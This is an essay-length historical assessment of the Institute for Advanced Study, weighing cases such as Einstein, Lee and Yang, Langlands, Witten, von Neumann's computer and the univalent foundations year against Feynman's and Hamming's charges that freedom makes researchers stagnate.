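In 1963 Paul Cohen of Stanford completed Gödel's work by showing that the continuum hypothesis cannot be proved from the usual axioms either. Gödel had tried to do this in the early 1940s but gave up. Cohen took his proof to Princeton for Gödel to check. Cohen had been a member of the Institute a few years earlier, so he too appears on its list of medallists, though he worked mainly on other kinds of mathematics while there.

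### Albert Einstein

Einstein was 54 when he settled in Princeton in 1933, 28 years after special relativity and 18 years after general relativity. He is an easy example for critics such as Hamming, who compared what people did before they came to the Institute with what they did afterwards, but it's hard to think of any physicist, there or anywhere else, who matched Einstein's early work at that age.

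Einstein did write one very influential paper at the Institute, with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen in 1935. They considered two particles that interact and then fly apart. A physicist who measures the near particle can use quantum mechanics to predict either the position or the momentum of the far one, depending on what they choose to measure. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that this choice can't affect something so far away, so the far particle must have had both a position and a momentum all along. Quantum mechanics doesn't supply both, so they concluded that it is incomplete.

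Podolsky was a member of the Institute at the time and Rosen was Einstein's assistant, so the Institute brought the three together. Podolsky wrote their paper, and Einstein complained that the formalism had smothered the main point. In 1964 John Bell found a way to test the assumptions behind the paper's argument, and later experiments went against the picture Einstein wanted. The paper still became important because it drew attention to entanglement, the link between the two particles in its argument, which physicists now use in quantum computing.

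A year later Einstein and Rosen concluded that gravitational waves, the ripples in space that general relativity seemed to predict, do not exist. The *Physical Review* sent their paper to a referee, who found an error. Einstein was not used to having his papers refereed and withdrew it in anger. The referee, Howard Robertson of Princeton University, went through the problem with Einstein's next assistant, Leopold Infeld, without revealing his role, and Einstein reversed the conclusion before publishing elsewhere. Detectors picked up gravitational waves in 2015. Einstein had as much freedom as any scientist alive, but he still needed a physicist at the nearby university to find his error.

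Einstein spent most of his years at the Institute on a unified field theory, which was supposed to derive gravity and electromagnetism from a single geometry of space and time. He tried one set of equations after another, and none led to a confirmed prediction. He had begun this search in Berlin in the 1920s, so it would be unfair to blame the Institute. But he largely ignored the nuclear forces that experimenters were exploring, and his post did not require him to study them.

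Einstein spent twenty years on an unpopular approach that failed, but the gamble was arguably reasonable. Somebody ought to try unpopular approaches, and Einstein, unlike a young physicist, could do so without endangering his career. This is probably the best argument for giving famous people secure posts.

### Yang and Lee

By the 1950s the Institute's physicists were following experiments more closely. Pais (1967), in *The Princeton period*, credited this to Oppenheimer. Shortly before he moved to Princeton in 1947, Oppenheimer wrote a discussion outline for a conference on Shelter Island, New York, where experimenters reported measurements of hydrogen that existing theory couldn't explain. He then brought five young researchers with him from Berkeley and took a leading part in the Institute's lively seminars. Pais was a professor there in those years and was writing for a memorial issue,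 so he had reasons to be generous to Oppenheimer.

Chen Ning Yang came as a member in 1949 and became a professor in 1955. Tsung-Dao Lee was a member from 1951 to 1953, and he and Yang wrote papers together on phase transitions, such as the boiling of a liquid. But they are best known for their work on parity, the principle that the mirror image of any physical process is also a possible process.

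In his Nobel lecture, *The law of parity conservation and other symmetry laws of physics*, Yang (1957) explained how he and Lee came to doubt that parity is always conserved. Experimenters had found two particles, the theta and the tau, whose masses agreed to within a fraction of a percent and whose lifetimes agreed to within about 20%. They looked like a single particle, but the theta decayed into two pions and the tau into three. Physicists give each particle a parity of +1 or −1, and a pion's is −1. Leaving aside complications from the pions' motion, two pions have a combined parity of (−1) × (−1) = +1, and three have −1. If parity stays the same in a decay, the theta and the tau had to be different particles.

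Yang said that he and Lee disliked the idea of giving up parity and turned to it out of frustration with everything else. They reviewed the evidence and found that nobody had tested parity in the weak interactions, the forces responsible for these decays and for some kinds of radioactivity. Many experiments seemed relevant, but their formulas contained only C² and C′², where C is the strength of the part of the force that conserves parity and C′ is the strength of the part that violates it. The experiments therefore couldn't distinguish the two parts. To detect a violation, experimenters had to measure something that depends on the product CC′.

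Lee and Yang (1956), in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*, suggested several ways to test whether weak interactions conserve parity. One was to line up the spins of radioactive cobalt nuclei with a magnetic field and count the electrons emitted in different directions. The electron intensity at an angle θ from the spin should be proportional to 1 + α cos θ, where α depends on CC′. If parity is conserved, α is zero and equal numbers of electrons come out forwards and backwards.

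Lee had already discussed this with Chien-Shiung Wu, an expert on radioactive decay who worked in the same building at Columbia University. In her account, which Lee quotes in *New Insights to Old Problems*, he came to her office early in the spring of 1956, and she gave up a trip to Europe and Asia to run the experiment before anybody else realised how important it was. On Christmas Eve she told him that the asymmetry was reproducible and huge, with α close to −1. The American Physical Society's *October 1956* (2022) reports that Wolfgang Pauli, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, heard about Wu's data two days after writing that he did not believe the Lord was "a weak left-hander". Lee and Yang won the Nobel Prize within a year, and Wu did not share it.

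The puzzle came from experimenters, and Lee and Yang worked on it while Lee was at Columbia and Yang was spending time at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. The two met twice a week during Yang's stay, according to San José State University. The paper mentions the Institute only in a footnote, as Yang's permanent address. In its notice of Lee's death, the Institute says that he received the prize "during his time at IAS", which is accurate because he had returned as a member for 1957–58, after the work was done.

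The Institute still helped by giving Yang and Lee two years in the same place early in their careers, and by paying Yang a salary without tying him to Princeton. He had used this freedom in the same way in 1953–54, when he shared an office at Brookhaven with Robert Mills. There they worked out the equations, now called Yang–Mills theory, that physicists later used to describe the strong and weak nuclear forces. Toynbee had suggested to Flexner that scholars should alternate between the Institute and active life. Yang more or less did so, and his two most famous papers came out of his time away.

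### Robert Langlands

The Langlands programme began with a letter from Robert Langlands to André Weil, a professor at the Institute. Langlands had been a member of the Institute in 1962–63, but by January 1967 he was teaching at Princeton University, discouraged about his work and planning to spend a year in Turkey. He and Weil both arrived early for a lecture in Princeton, and Langlands began to tell him about an idea. He followed this up with a letter of 17 handwritten pages, and told Weil he could throw it away if he did not want to read it as pure speculation.

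The idea connects two distant parts of mathematics, number theory and analysis. Number theorists often study an equation by counting, for each prime number, how many solutions it has if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Langlands conjectured that for a huge class of equations these counts also come from automorphic forms, highly symmetrical functions that mathematicians study using analysis. If he was right, one could answer a hard question about equations by turning it into a question about functions.

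Weil had Langlands's letter typed, and copies circulated. The Institute made Langlands a professor in 1972, when his programme was already five years old. The Institute therefore can't take credit for the original idea, except for keeping Weil in Princeton, where Langlands, then a discouraged younger mathematician, could meet him by chance.

The Institute deserves more credit for what came later. Langlands proved an important case, base change, while he was there in the 1970s. Ngô Bảo Châu completed another part, the proof of the fundamental lemma, in 2008 during a three-year membership. Langlands had expected this family of identities to be a fairly routine step, but proving it took mathematicians about three decades. Ngô had already proved a large special case in France with Gérard Laumon. His 2010 Fields Medal is one of those most clearly connected to the Institute, because he finished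 the prize-winning work there, on a problem that one of its professors had posed.

Base change also gave Andrew Wiles a starting point for his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. From 1986 Wiles worked on the problem for seven years, telling almost nobody. He published a little on other things, partly so people wouldn't wonder what he was doing. A funder who wanted yearly progress on Fermat would have seen none until 1993.

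Wiles's seven years of work on Fermat's Last Theorem are the best-known long silence in modern mathematics to end in a major result, but he spent most of them outside the Institute. He held a chair at Princeton University, where he went on teaching, and was a member of the Institute for only one term of that time, in spring 1992. He also needed help to finish. Before he announced the proof, he took a colleague, Nicholas Katz, through much of it under cover of a lecture course. Katz then refereed the paper and asked about a step that turned out to be a serious gap. Wiles needed another year, and the help of his former student Richard Taylor, to repair it. His story is good evidence for protecting people who have nothing to show for years, but an ordinary tenured post gave him enough protection.

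### Edward Witten

Witten's career is the strongest case for a permanent post. He became a professor at the Institute in 1987, after seven years as a professor at Princeton University, and has stayed ever since. He was already famous by then, among other things for using ideas from physics to give a short proof that the total energy of an isolated system in general relativity can't be negative. He won the Fields Medal in 1990 for both this earlier work and what he did just after he arrived.

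The newer work was about knots. Mathematicians had a formula, the Jones polynomial, that helps tell one knot from another, but they didn't understand why it worked. Witten showed that it follows naturally from a quantum field theory in three dimensions. The mathematician Michael Atiyah had posed the problem and urged Witten to work on it, and they discussed it at a conference in Wales in 1988.

Witten made his best-known contribution to physics in 1995, in string theory, where the basic objects are tiny vibrating strings instead of point particles. Physicists hope the theory will reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics. By 1995 they had five versions of it, which was awkward for a theory meant to describe everything. Witten used clues that he and others had found to argue that all five are limiting cases of a single theory in eleven dimensions, which he called M-theory. The Institute offered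 him time, a steady supply of young string theorists as members, and mathematicians a short walk away.

How much this work achieved depends on whether one judges it as mathematics or as physics. Mathematicians have turned many of Witten's ideas into theorems, some of which solved problems unrelated to strings. But no experiment has confirmed string theory, and the effects that would reveal it are probably far beyond the reach of existing accelerators. It is also unclear how much Witten's move to the Institute mattered, since he was already doing so well at Princeton University.

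### The kinds of work the record favours

The successes cost little, because Gödel, Langlands and Witten needed only salaries, a library and people to talk to. When the work needed equipment, as the test of parity conservation did, somebody else paid for it. The laureates from laboratory sciences on the Institute's list mostly came as visitors, so their success is very weak evidence of how this arrangement would suit a field that depends on experiments.

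Most of the successes were also proofs, or conjectures precise enough for others to prove. Other mathematicians can check a finished proof even if it took seven years, so nobody has to decide in year four whether it is going well. That makes a long wait easier to tolerate. Wrong proofs also tend to come to light, as Gödel found in 1970 and Wiles in 1993. Einstein had no such test for his unified theory. He could always adjust the equations, and without a decisive experiment or a theorem to prove, he had little way of knowing when to stop.

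The record offers much less support for leaving people alone. In most of these stories, the result depended on a particular person outside the researcher's own project: Weil, Atiyah, Wu, Katz, or the referee who caught Einstein's mistake. Some of them worked at the Institute, and others worked nearby or met the researcher at a conference. Their help was often unplanned, but it would have been much less likely in a remote place with a dozen scholars.

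The cases also don't strongly support appointing people for life. Gödel did his work on the continuum hypothesis during and between temporary stays, and Ngô and Villani were members. In his first year as a member, Selberg found a new, more elementary proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out. Witten's work and Langlands's later work do support permanent appointments, but both men had done outstanding work at a university before the Institute appointed them.

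Finally, prizes are a poor guide to much of what the Institute does. History has no equivalent of the Fields Medal, and a good edition of medieval documents may take ten years and never make the news. The Nobel and Fields lists also leave out the computer that von Neumann's team built at the Institute and the work there on new foundations for mathematics. Nor do they show how many members solved nothing during their year there, which one would need to know to estimate the cost of a success.

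## Two Institute projects that had a set goal

The Institute is also well known for its early computer and its 2013 book on new foundations for mathematics. Both came from teams that shared a goal, and the computer's builders also had contracts to fulfil and reports to file. It is therefore unclear how much of the credit belongs to the Institute's usual practice of leaving people alone.

### Von Neumann's computer

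In December 1944 Veblen drafted a description of the Institute for its director, Aydelotte. According to Stern, Veblen praised "the absence of a specified program of research" in the draft. About a year later, von Neumann was hiring engineers to build a computer there.

Von Neumann set the goal himself. During the war he had worked on explosions, whose equations are nonlinear, meaning that doubling a cause doesn't double its effect. Such equations can rarely be solved with pencil and paper. He thought a fast machine could work through many particular cases and give mathematicians clues about what to prove. He had already helped design a computer called EDVAC at the University of Pennsylvania.

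George Dyson reports in *An Artificially Created Universe* that von Neumann asked for about $100,000 a year for three years. He argued that government laboratories built machines for special purposes, and that a company's existing procedures would get in the way of a fresh start. He concluded that a purely scientific organisation should do the work.

Many of his colleagues disagreed. The Institute's mathematicians expected people who had done applied work during the war to drop it afterwards, and von Neumann's wife Klári recalled that his interest in tools other than blackboard and chalk horrified some of them. The humanists worried about money, since the project would triple the School of Mathematics' budget, and about space. Elias Lowe, an expert on ancient handwriting, cabled Aydelotte: "Mathematicians in our wing? Over my dead body! And yours?"

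Einstein objected to a proposal for a nuclear laboratory in the Institute's woods, warning his colleagues about secret war work. His warning also applied to the computer project, which Aydelotte and von Neumann hoped would attract government contracts. Aydelotte also badly wanted to keep von Neumann, and he let the project go ahead.

Contracts with the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for America's nuclear weapons, paid for most of the work, while the Institute provided a building, staff and some money. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Finding Aid for the Electronic Computer Project (ECP) Records*, IBM gave no financial support. But the Institute's *Report of the Director, 1948-1953* (1954) thanks IBM for $20,000 a year for five years towards applied mathematics, so the company probably helped at least indirectly.

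The computer project and the race to build a hydrogen bomb sped each other up. Dyson describes a bargain in which the scientists got computers and the military got bombs. In his report to the trustees, Oppenheimer mentioned calculations about numbers, fluids, stars and the weather, but not weapons.

About a dozen engineers in their twenties and thirties built the machine under Julian Bigelow. They were salaried employees, not members, and they had to account for their time. The Institute's *Electronic Computer Project*, a list of the group's publications, includes a progress report every six months from January 1947 to January 1949. The next report in the series is dated September 1951, but the group kept sending the Army and Navy separate reports in between.

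Von Neumann, Herman Goldstine and Arthur Burks had published the logical plan in June 1946. They put a program's instructions in the same memory as its numbers, so users could give the machine a new task by loading new instructions. A program could also change its own instructions as it ran. The memory held 1,024 "words" of 40 binary digits each, or about five kilobytes. It used 40 cathode-ray tubes, the kind once used in televisions, and each tube stored a grid of 32 by 32 digits. Every tube held one digit of each word, so the machine could fetch a whole word in 24 microseconds by reading the same position on all 40 tubes at once.

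The engineers had planned to use the Selectron, a memory tube that the electronics company RCA was developing nearby. But RCA gave priority to colour television, according to The RCA Selectron's *The people of the Institute for Advanced Study*, and the team eventually switched to cathode-ray tubes.

Accounts disagree about when the computer started working, partly because it did so in stages. Gerald Estrin, one of the engineers, dated the first connection of the memory to the arithmetic unit to about 1950 in *A Description of the Electronic Computer at the Institute for Advanced Studies*. According to the Institute's archive, calculations began in the summer of 1951 and the team finished the machine in January 1952. The project didn't exist until 1945, though some accounts say the team was building the computer in the basement of Fuld Hall, the main building, from 1942. The finished computer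 stood in a one-storey brick building at the end of Olden Lane.

The work therefore took nearly twice as long as von Neumann had proposed. It probably went over budget too, though Dyson puts the total cost at less than $1 million. A strict funder might have called the project a failure in 1949, when the three years were up and there was no working computer.

The published designs were at least as important as the machine. By March 1953 other institutions had completed eight copies. Dyson estimates that the world then had 53 kilobytes of high-speed computer memory, of which the Institute's computer and its copies had 37. Some of the ideas came from the earlier work in Pennsylvania. Willis Ware, one of the engineers, thought that people would probably never settle who deserved credit for the ideas.

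Pure mathematicians also used the computer. The Harvard Crimson's *Institute For Advanced Study Frees Scholar From Class, Tests, Students* (1953) reported that it had done 20 million multiplications in six hours to answer a question from the 19th-century mathematician Ernst Kummer. The results only suggested that a pattern Kummer had noticed in small cases fades in larger ones, which two mathematicians proved in 1979. This was the kind of clue that von Neumann wanted from the computer. He also let a visiting biologist, Nils Barricelli, use it to simulate evolution among strings of numbers, which military funders probably hadn't requested.

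### Forecasting the weather

The weather group began in 1946, alongside the computer project. The meteorologist Jule Charney led it with von Neumann. The Navy paid for it at first, and the Air Force shared the cost from 1951.

In principle, one can forecast the weather from the laws of physics. A forecaster divides the atmosphere into a grid, enters today's measurements, calculates how they will change over a short time, and repeats the calculation until it reaches tomorrow. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried this by hand and in 1922 published a forecast that was badly wrong. Apart from the amount of arithmetic, one problem is that the full equations also describe sound waves and other fast waves, which hardly affect the weather but require the calculation to use tiny time steps. Charney worked out simpler equations that leave out these waves.

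From 1948 the group used a series of models, starting with very simple ones. The Institute's computer wasn't ready by 1950, so they borrowed ENIAC, an Army computer in Maryland, which took about a day to calculate a one-day forecast. The model they ran on ENIAC treated the atmosphere as a single layer. It could predict how existing weather systems would move, but not how a new storm would form, because storms draw energy from temperature differences that the model left out.

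Once the group had the Institute's computer, they developed a model that could predict new storms. By early 1953 the model had reproduced a great storm that struck the Appalachians in November 1950. It later did the same for storms in November 1952 and November 1953. Oppenheimer told the trustees that there was no longer any doubt that the new methods were more accurate than all the standard ones.

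Three storms were not enough to justify such confidence, especially since the group already knew what had happened in at least the first two. But they convinced the civil and military weather services, which decided in late 1953 to set up a joint forecasting unit in Washington. The unit began regular forecasts in 1955. These were often no better than those experienced people made without a computer, and the unit took several years to improve them.

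The group could quickly find out that they were wrong by checking their models against the weather, whereas Einstein had no such quick check in his search for a unified theory. If a model failed to produce a storm, they knew that it was missing something and could try to add it. They also did theoretical work, showing, for example, that travelling high- and low-pressure systems supply the energy that keeps the westerly winds blowing despite friction.

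The work also depended on visiting meteorologists, who came from Oslo, Stockholm, Copenhagen, London, Tokyo and the US Weather Bureau. Research groups in several of their countries took up the method. The Institute was already good at hosting visitors for a year or two, and this project gave them a common problem to work on when they arrived.

### Why the Institute gave the computer away

The Institute transferred the computer to Princeton University in the summer of 1957. The Harvard Crimson's *The Institute* (1957) explained that building it at first raised problems worthy of a mathematician like von Neumann, but companies had since improved on the design. The Institute did not think it should maintain an old machine as a laboratory instrument. It had also lost the people who cared most about the project. Von Neumann left for the Atomic Energy Commission in 1955 and died in February 1957,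 and Charney had moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The university got a little more use out of the computer. A former student recalled in the Princeton Alumni Weekly that he had managed the undergraduates who ran it in the evenings in 1957–58, and that he had used it for his thesis. The surviving logbooks stop in July 1958, though the archive describes the machine as fully functional until 1960. It is now in the Smithsonian's collection.

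Freeman Dyson, George's father and a professor at the Institute at the time, later blamed the closure on snobbery and thought it a disaster for science. He had a point, because an outdated machine was a reason to replace the machine rather than abandon computing, which had hardly begun as a subject. But staying in the field would have required more engineers, equipment and military contracts, and a new leader whom the existing professors would accept. The faculty preferred to keep the Institute a place for theory, and gave up an early lead in what became one of the century's most important sciences.

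### The year on univalent foundations

The second project began after Vladimir Voevodsky, a professor at the Institute and a Fields medallist, discovered errors in his own published proofs that other experts had missed for years. He concluded that mathematicians would need computers to check their more complicated arguments.

Programs called proof assistants can already do this, but someone has to write out the proof in a formal language, which is slow, especially when the language doesn't match the way mathematicians think. In set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, every object is a set, even a number. Von Neumann defined 3 as the set {0, 1, 2}, while an earlier definition by Ernst Zermelo makes it {2}. So 1 is a member of 3 under von Neumann's definition but not under Zermelo's. Mathematicians ignore this difference because arithmetic works the same way with either definition,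 but someone using a proof assistant may have to prove separately that a theorem about one version also holds for the other.

Univalent foundations use type theory instead. In type theory every object has a type, such as "whole number". A statement is also a type, and the objects of that type are its proofs. To check a proof, a computer only has to check that an expression has the right type, which is routine.

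The new part came from homotopy theory, the study of shapes that one can stretch and bend. One can picture a type as a space and its objects as points in that space. A proof that two objects are equal is then a path from one point to the other. There may be several different paths between two points, so there may also be several different ways for two objects to be equal. Voevodsky added a rule called the univalence axiom. For any two types A and B, it states that

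(A = B) ≃ (A ≃ B)

The symbol ≃ means "is equivalent to", which is roughly to say that one can translate between A and B in both directions without losing anything. According to the axiom, each such translation corresponds to a way for A and B to be equal. For example, if two constructions of the whole numbers are equivalent, they are equal, so every theorem about one also holds for the other.

Voevodsky organised a special year on univalent foundations in 2012–13 with the logician Steve Awodey and the computer scientist Thierry Coquand. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations and the Large-Scale Formalization of Mathematics*, 32 researchers from computer science, logic and mathematics came for a programme of weekly seminars and lectures. They were hosted by the Institute's School of Mathematics, whose regular funders include the National Science Foundation.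 The organisers chose the theme in advance but didn't promise a particular result.

The participants wrote in the foreword to *Homotopy Type Theory*, the book that came out of the year, that they "did not set out to write a book." Much of their mathematics existed only as computer code, and they wanted to find a way to explain it in ordinary prose. One participant recalled in *The HoTT Book* (2013), a post announcing the book, that they began writing up their results as if they were book chapters, partly to make themselves agree on terms and notation. Eventually they noticed they had the makings of a real book. About two dozen of them wrote some 600 pages in less than half a year.

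The participants wrote the homotopy type theory book on GitHub, a website where programmers work on shared files and can see who changed what. In the blog post *Homotopy type theory book is out* (2013), Andrej Bauer, one of the authors, contrasted this with the usual image of the mathematician as a lone thinker. He wrote that the group shared ideas so freely that they forgot who had thought of what, and had to work to reconstruct the history. He gave much of the credit to the spirit of collaboration at the Institute. The participants saw each other at seminars almost every day for most of a year, so someone who disliked a definition could argue about it in person that afternoon.

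Bauer had just finished a successful project with people he liked, so his account may be generous. The speed is also slightly less surprising than it sounds, because some of the material was already published or well known to specialists. But two dozen authors still had to agree on how to present it, and disagreements over notation alone can delay a group that size for months.

Besides writing the book, participants proved classic results of homotopy theory in the new system, checked them with a proof assistant called Coq, and started work on a new proof assistant, according to *Homotopy type theory*, a summary of the year's work. In the original system, univalence was simply assumed, so a calculation that relied on it could get stuck. Coquand and others later solved this problem, which the book had left open, by designing a version of type theory in which such calculations can finish.

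The larger goal of giving mathematics a new foundation has had less success. Most mathematicians haven't adopted univalent foundations, and the widely used library of checked proofs for the proof assistant Lean relies on a type theory incompatible with univalence.

### How much the freedom helped

Freedom mattered most when von Neumann and Voevodsky chose their goals. Von Neumann wanted a general-purpose computer at a time when government laboratories were mostly building specialised ones. Voevodsky turned to computer-checked proofs after becoming known for work in a different part of mathematics, and an ordinary grant committee might have questioned the change. As professors at the Institute, both could spend years on an unfamiliar subject without risking their jobs, and could invite people who knew parts of it better than they did.

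But neither project would have got far on this freedom alone. The computer needed engineers, and the Institute couldn't easily have paid for them itself. In 1952–53 it spent about $800,000 of its own money in total, plus almost $400,000 from outside, mostly from the government. The contracts also committed the group to finishing the machine, even when the memory tubes were late. Veblen, who in 1944 had praised the lack of a research programme, told a trustee in April 1946 that the Institute would have to depend considerably on government money.

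The book project needed much less structure, but it did need some. The participants had a common subject, agreed conventions and a shared set of files, and they knew that most of them would go home in the summer. Together these had some of the effect of a deadline.

The computer is therefore a counterexample to the claim that the Institute proves the value of having no deliverables. Its builders promised a machine and delivered it late, and it was very influential. The book is better evidence for the claim, since nobody had commissioned it. If the organisers had needed to promise a result in advance, they might have promised a new proof assistant or a list of theorems, and the participants might never have found out how much they needed a readable account. But the participants set themselves a deliverable once they knew what it should be. The two projects suggest that researchers should have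 a large say in what they promise and when, which is a weaker conclusion than that they should promise nothing.

Even this conclusion comes from two famous successes. Most special years have produced nothing as well known as the book, and many government contracts have paid for machines that nobody copied.

Still, a special year is a fairly cheap way to test a new subject. At the Institute's current average cost of about $325,000 per scholar, 32 people would cost roughly $10 million if they all stayed for the full year. The same money, invested as an endowment, would support one or two people permanently.

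## The charge that freedom makes researchers stagnate

Before the Institute opened, Charles Beard and Arnold Toynbee warned Flexner that scholars with nothing to do but think might stop producing. Later critics who had seen the Institute thought this had happened, but they disagreed about why. Some blamed the lack of students and experimenters, while others blamed fame, comfort or the professors' distance from one another. The cause matters to anyone who wants to copy the Institute, because giving researchers students won't undo the effects of fame, and researchers can still feel isolated when there are plenty of seminars.

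### Nobody to ask questions

Richard Feynman, who shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in physics, watched the Institute from nearby as a graduate student at Princeton University around 1940. In *The Dignified Professor* (Feynman and Leighton, 1985), a chapter of his memoirs, he described great minds sitting in a lovely house by the woods with no classes or obligations, and called them "poor bastards". He thought they ran out of ideas because they had no contact with experimenters and didn't have to answer students' questions.

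Students often asked Feynman questions about, or close to, profound problems that he had worked on and given up. Even if they didn't see the subtleties, their questions reminded him of the problems, and he could try again. Preparing a class also made him go over elementary things he knew well. He was pleased if he thought of a new way to present them, but the old way was good enough for the class. He admitted that teaching was a terrible nuisance whenever his research was going well.

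Feynman's account of how a physicist gets ideas is plausible, but it is weak evidence about the Institute. He named nobody who had stopped having ideas there. During his student years, the Institute's professors included von Neumann, who was extraordinarily productive, and Gödel, then a member, had just finished his work on the continuum hypothesis there.

Defenders of the Institute reply that colleagues can provide the contact. The Harvard Crimson's *The Institute Frontier of Learning* (1957) reported the Institute's claim that a visiting mathematician could find out about anything important in current research there, and called it almost completely justified. This is a good answer to the worry that the mathematicians would fall behind. But experts mostly tell each other what is new, and are less likely than students to ask why anyone believes the old material. Mathematicians also can't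 tell a physicist what experimenters have just found, and it was new experimental results that set Lee and Yang thinking about parity.

### Guilt and the wobbling plate

Feynman also argued that teaching protects a physicist's morale. In a bad month, a physicist with a class to teach can tell himself that he is at least doing something useful. Without a class he has only his research, and if it isn't going anywhere, "a kind of guilt or depression worms inside of you", which makes new ideas even less likely. Feynman said he would never accept a job that didn't involve teaching.

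But Feynman's own worst dry spell came while he was teaching. After the war he joined Cornell University, where he had students, an experimental laboratory, and the theorist Hans Bethe to talk to. He gave careful lectures and read the *Arabian Nights* in the library, but when he tried to start research, he wrote a sentence or two about gamma rays and got stuck. This seemed to last for years, though he later worked out that it must have been shorter. He blamed the war and the death of his wife, and realised only afterwards how much work good lectures take. Teaching may therefore have helped cause this dry spell, although he argued that it makes such periods easier to bear.

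Other employers kept offering him jobs, and each offer depressed him further because they expected him to accomplish something. Then the Institute offered him a professorship. It knew he thought the place too theoretical, so it proposed a special post, half at Princeton University and half at the Institute, which would have given him the students and experimenters he thought its professors lacked. He considered the arrangement ideal, but the offer seemed absurd to him because he believed nobody could be as good as the Institute seemed to think he was, and he stayed at Cornell.

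The absurdity cheered him up. He reasoned that if the Institute and Cornell had overestimated him, that was their mistake and not his failing. Around the same time Robert Wilson, the head of Cornell's laboratory, told him that he was teaching well and that the university took all the risk when it hired a professor. Feynman decided to play with physics again, whether or not the results mattered.

Within a week, Feynman saw somebody in the cafeteria throw a plate into the air. It wobbled as it spun, and he worked out how the two motions were related. When Bethe asked why this was important, Feynman said it wasn't, and that he was doing it "for the fun of it". He went on from the plate to electron orbits, and then to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, where his work won him the Nobel Prize. He remembered the plate spinning twice as fast as it wobbled, but a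 thin disc wobbles twice as fast as it spins. The slip is harmless, but he was describing events from about forty years earlier and may have tidied up other parts of the story too.

Feynman had been teaching all along, so teaching alone didn't cure him. He recovered when he stopped expecting his work to be important, and the Institute's freedom is meant to make that possible. But Wilson began by praising his classes, and Feynman said his pleasant teaching job was one reason he felt able to play. He may have felt free to study wobbling plates because he had already earned his salary. If so, he needed both a modest duty and permission to do unimportant research, and the post he turned down would have offered both.

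Better evidence for the guilt comes from inside the Institute. In *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Pais and Crease, 2006), Pais recalled a "November Depression" among the young physicists who came as temporary members. They had been the best students at their universities and were now among people who had been the best at theirs. They could do whatever they liked, which Pais called a culture shock. Once the excitement of arriving had worn off, almost every new group became depressed. Pais visited them in their offices, asked how the work was going, and told them that the place was peculiar and they would be fine in a while. A fair number recovered and later became professors around the world. Others broke down, and occasionally one or two packed up and disappeared.

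Pais had been through this himself and watched it happen to others, so his account is better evidence than Feynman's brief view from outside. But he didn't count the cases, and he added that starting a career is rarely easy anywhere. Some of the distress came from researchers comparing themselves with brilliant colleagues, which also happens in good university departments. The distress started within a few months of arrival, so it differs from a professor slowly running out of ideas over twenty years. Pais dealt with it by arranging regular visits from an older colleague, without giving anybody classes to teach.

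### Fame, comfort and old problems

Richard Hamming, the mathematician who invented codes that let computers correct errors in their data, spent thirty years at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. In *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986), a talk about why so few able scientists do great work, he said the Institute had ruined more good scientists than any institution had created. He said they were "superb before they got there and were only good afterwards".

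Hamming blamed much of the stagnation on fame. He argued that great discoveries often grow from small problems, which famous scientists feel are beneath them. His main example was Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and then, in Hamming's view, couldn't find a problem important enough to follow it. Another was Walter Brattain, one of the inventors of the transistor. On the day he won a Nobel Prize, Brattain promised, almost in tears, not to let it change him. Hamming thought that within a few weeks Brattain could work only on great problems.

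But Shannon and Brattain were both at Bell Labs when they became famous. Shannon had spent a year at the Institute in 1940–41, several years before he published information theory, so his career is poor evidence that the Institute makes researchers stagnate. If fame slows researchers down, it may be why the Institute's professors slowed down, and they might have slowed down just as much at Harvard.

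Freedom could still make the problem worse. Bill Pfann, who didn't seem to know much mathematics, once brought Hamming some equations about zone melting, a way of purifying solids. Pfann's own department thought little of the idea. Hamming did some analysis for him, taught him to use the computer and gave him machine time. The method turned out to be what Bell Labs needed to purify materials for transistors. A professor at the Institute was much less likely to get a visitor like Pfann, and had no duty to help one.

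Hamming also thought that comfortable working conditions were often bad for research. Bell Labs wouldn't give him the roomful of programmers that companies usually needed to use a computer, so he tried to make the machine write its own programs, which put him at the frontier of computer science. Another time, he was using a clumsy method to solve a military problem on a digital computer when he realised that he would have to file a report, and that supporters of the rival analog computers would look for flaws in it. So he worked out a better method with a proper theory behind it, and engineers used it for years.

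These stories show that difficulties can be useful, but Hamming didn't count the projects that died for lack of programmers. He also worked hard to escape the pressures he praised. For ten years he told his managers to move the computing service out of the research department, because running other people's problems left no time for research. When an officer demanded an answer by Friday, Hamming objected to the deadline and later got permission to set his own. He kept Friday afternoons for "great thoughts". He seems to have wanted a steady supply of other people's problems and the right to turn many of them down.

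Hamming and Feynman also disagreed about expectations. It helped Hamming greatly that everybody at Bell Labs expected good work from him, and he sometimes promised results before he knew how to get them, to force himself to perform. Similar expectations had made Feynman miserable. An institute that suited one of them could therefore leave the other unable to work.

In a later version of the talk, which he published as a book chapter in the 1990s, Hamming gave a more specific explanation. He wrote that most of the Institute's great scientists stayed there and kept working on the problems that had got them hired, after those problems had stopped mattering much to anyone else. He thought researchers should change fields about every seven years, before they used up their ideas, and said he would give management the right to force a change after ten years.

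He made an exception for von Neumann, who had escaped the "closed atmosphere of the place". A man who had worked with von Neumann told Web of Stories that people at Princeton shunned him over the computer. Von Neumann accepted a post in Los Angeles because he wanted to be where people really needed him. This supports Hamming's view that contact with practical problems keeps a scientist going. But the Institute's freedom had also let von Neumann start the computer project, and it later let Voevodsky change fields. It would also have let a professor keep doing the same thing for thirty years.

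### Why good scientists do worse after an appointment

Hamming's main evidence was a comparison of people's work before and after they came to the Institute. But because of regression to the mean, people hired for outstanding work tend to do less well afterwards, even if the institute that hires them does them no harm.

Suppose that one could score every scientist's work in two successive decades, and that the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.6. (This figure is invented. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first score predicts the second perfectly, and 0 that it is no help at all.) An institute hires people whose first score is three standard deviations above average, where a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If the average and the spread stay the same, the expected second score is

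0.6 × 3 = 1.8

standard deviations above average. This happens because a score of 3 usually reflects both lasting ability and temporary good fortune, such as finding the right collaborator or a problem that was ready to be solved. In this example, ability accounts for 1.8 of the 3 on average. Good fortune accounts for the other 1.2, and there is no reason to expect it to return.

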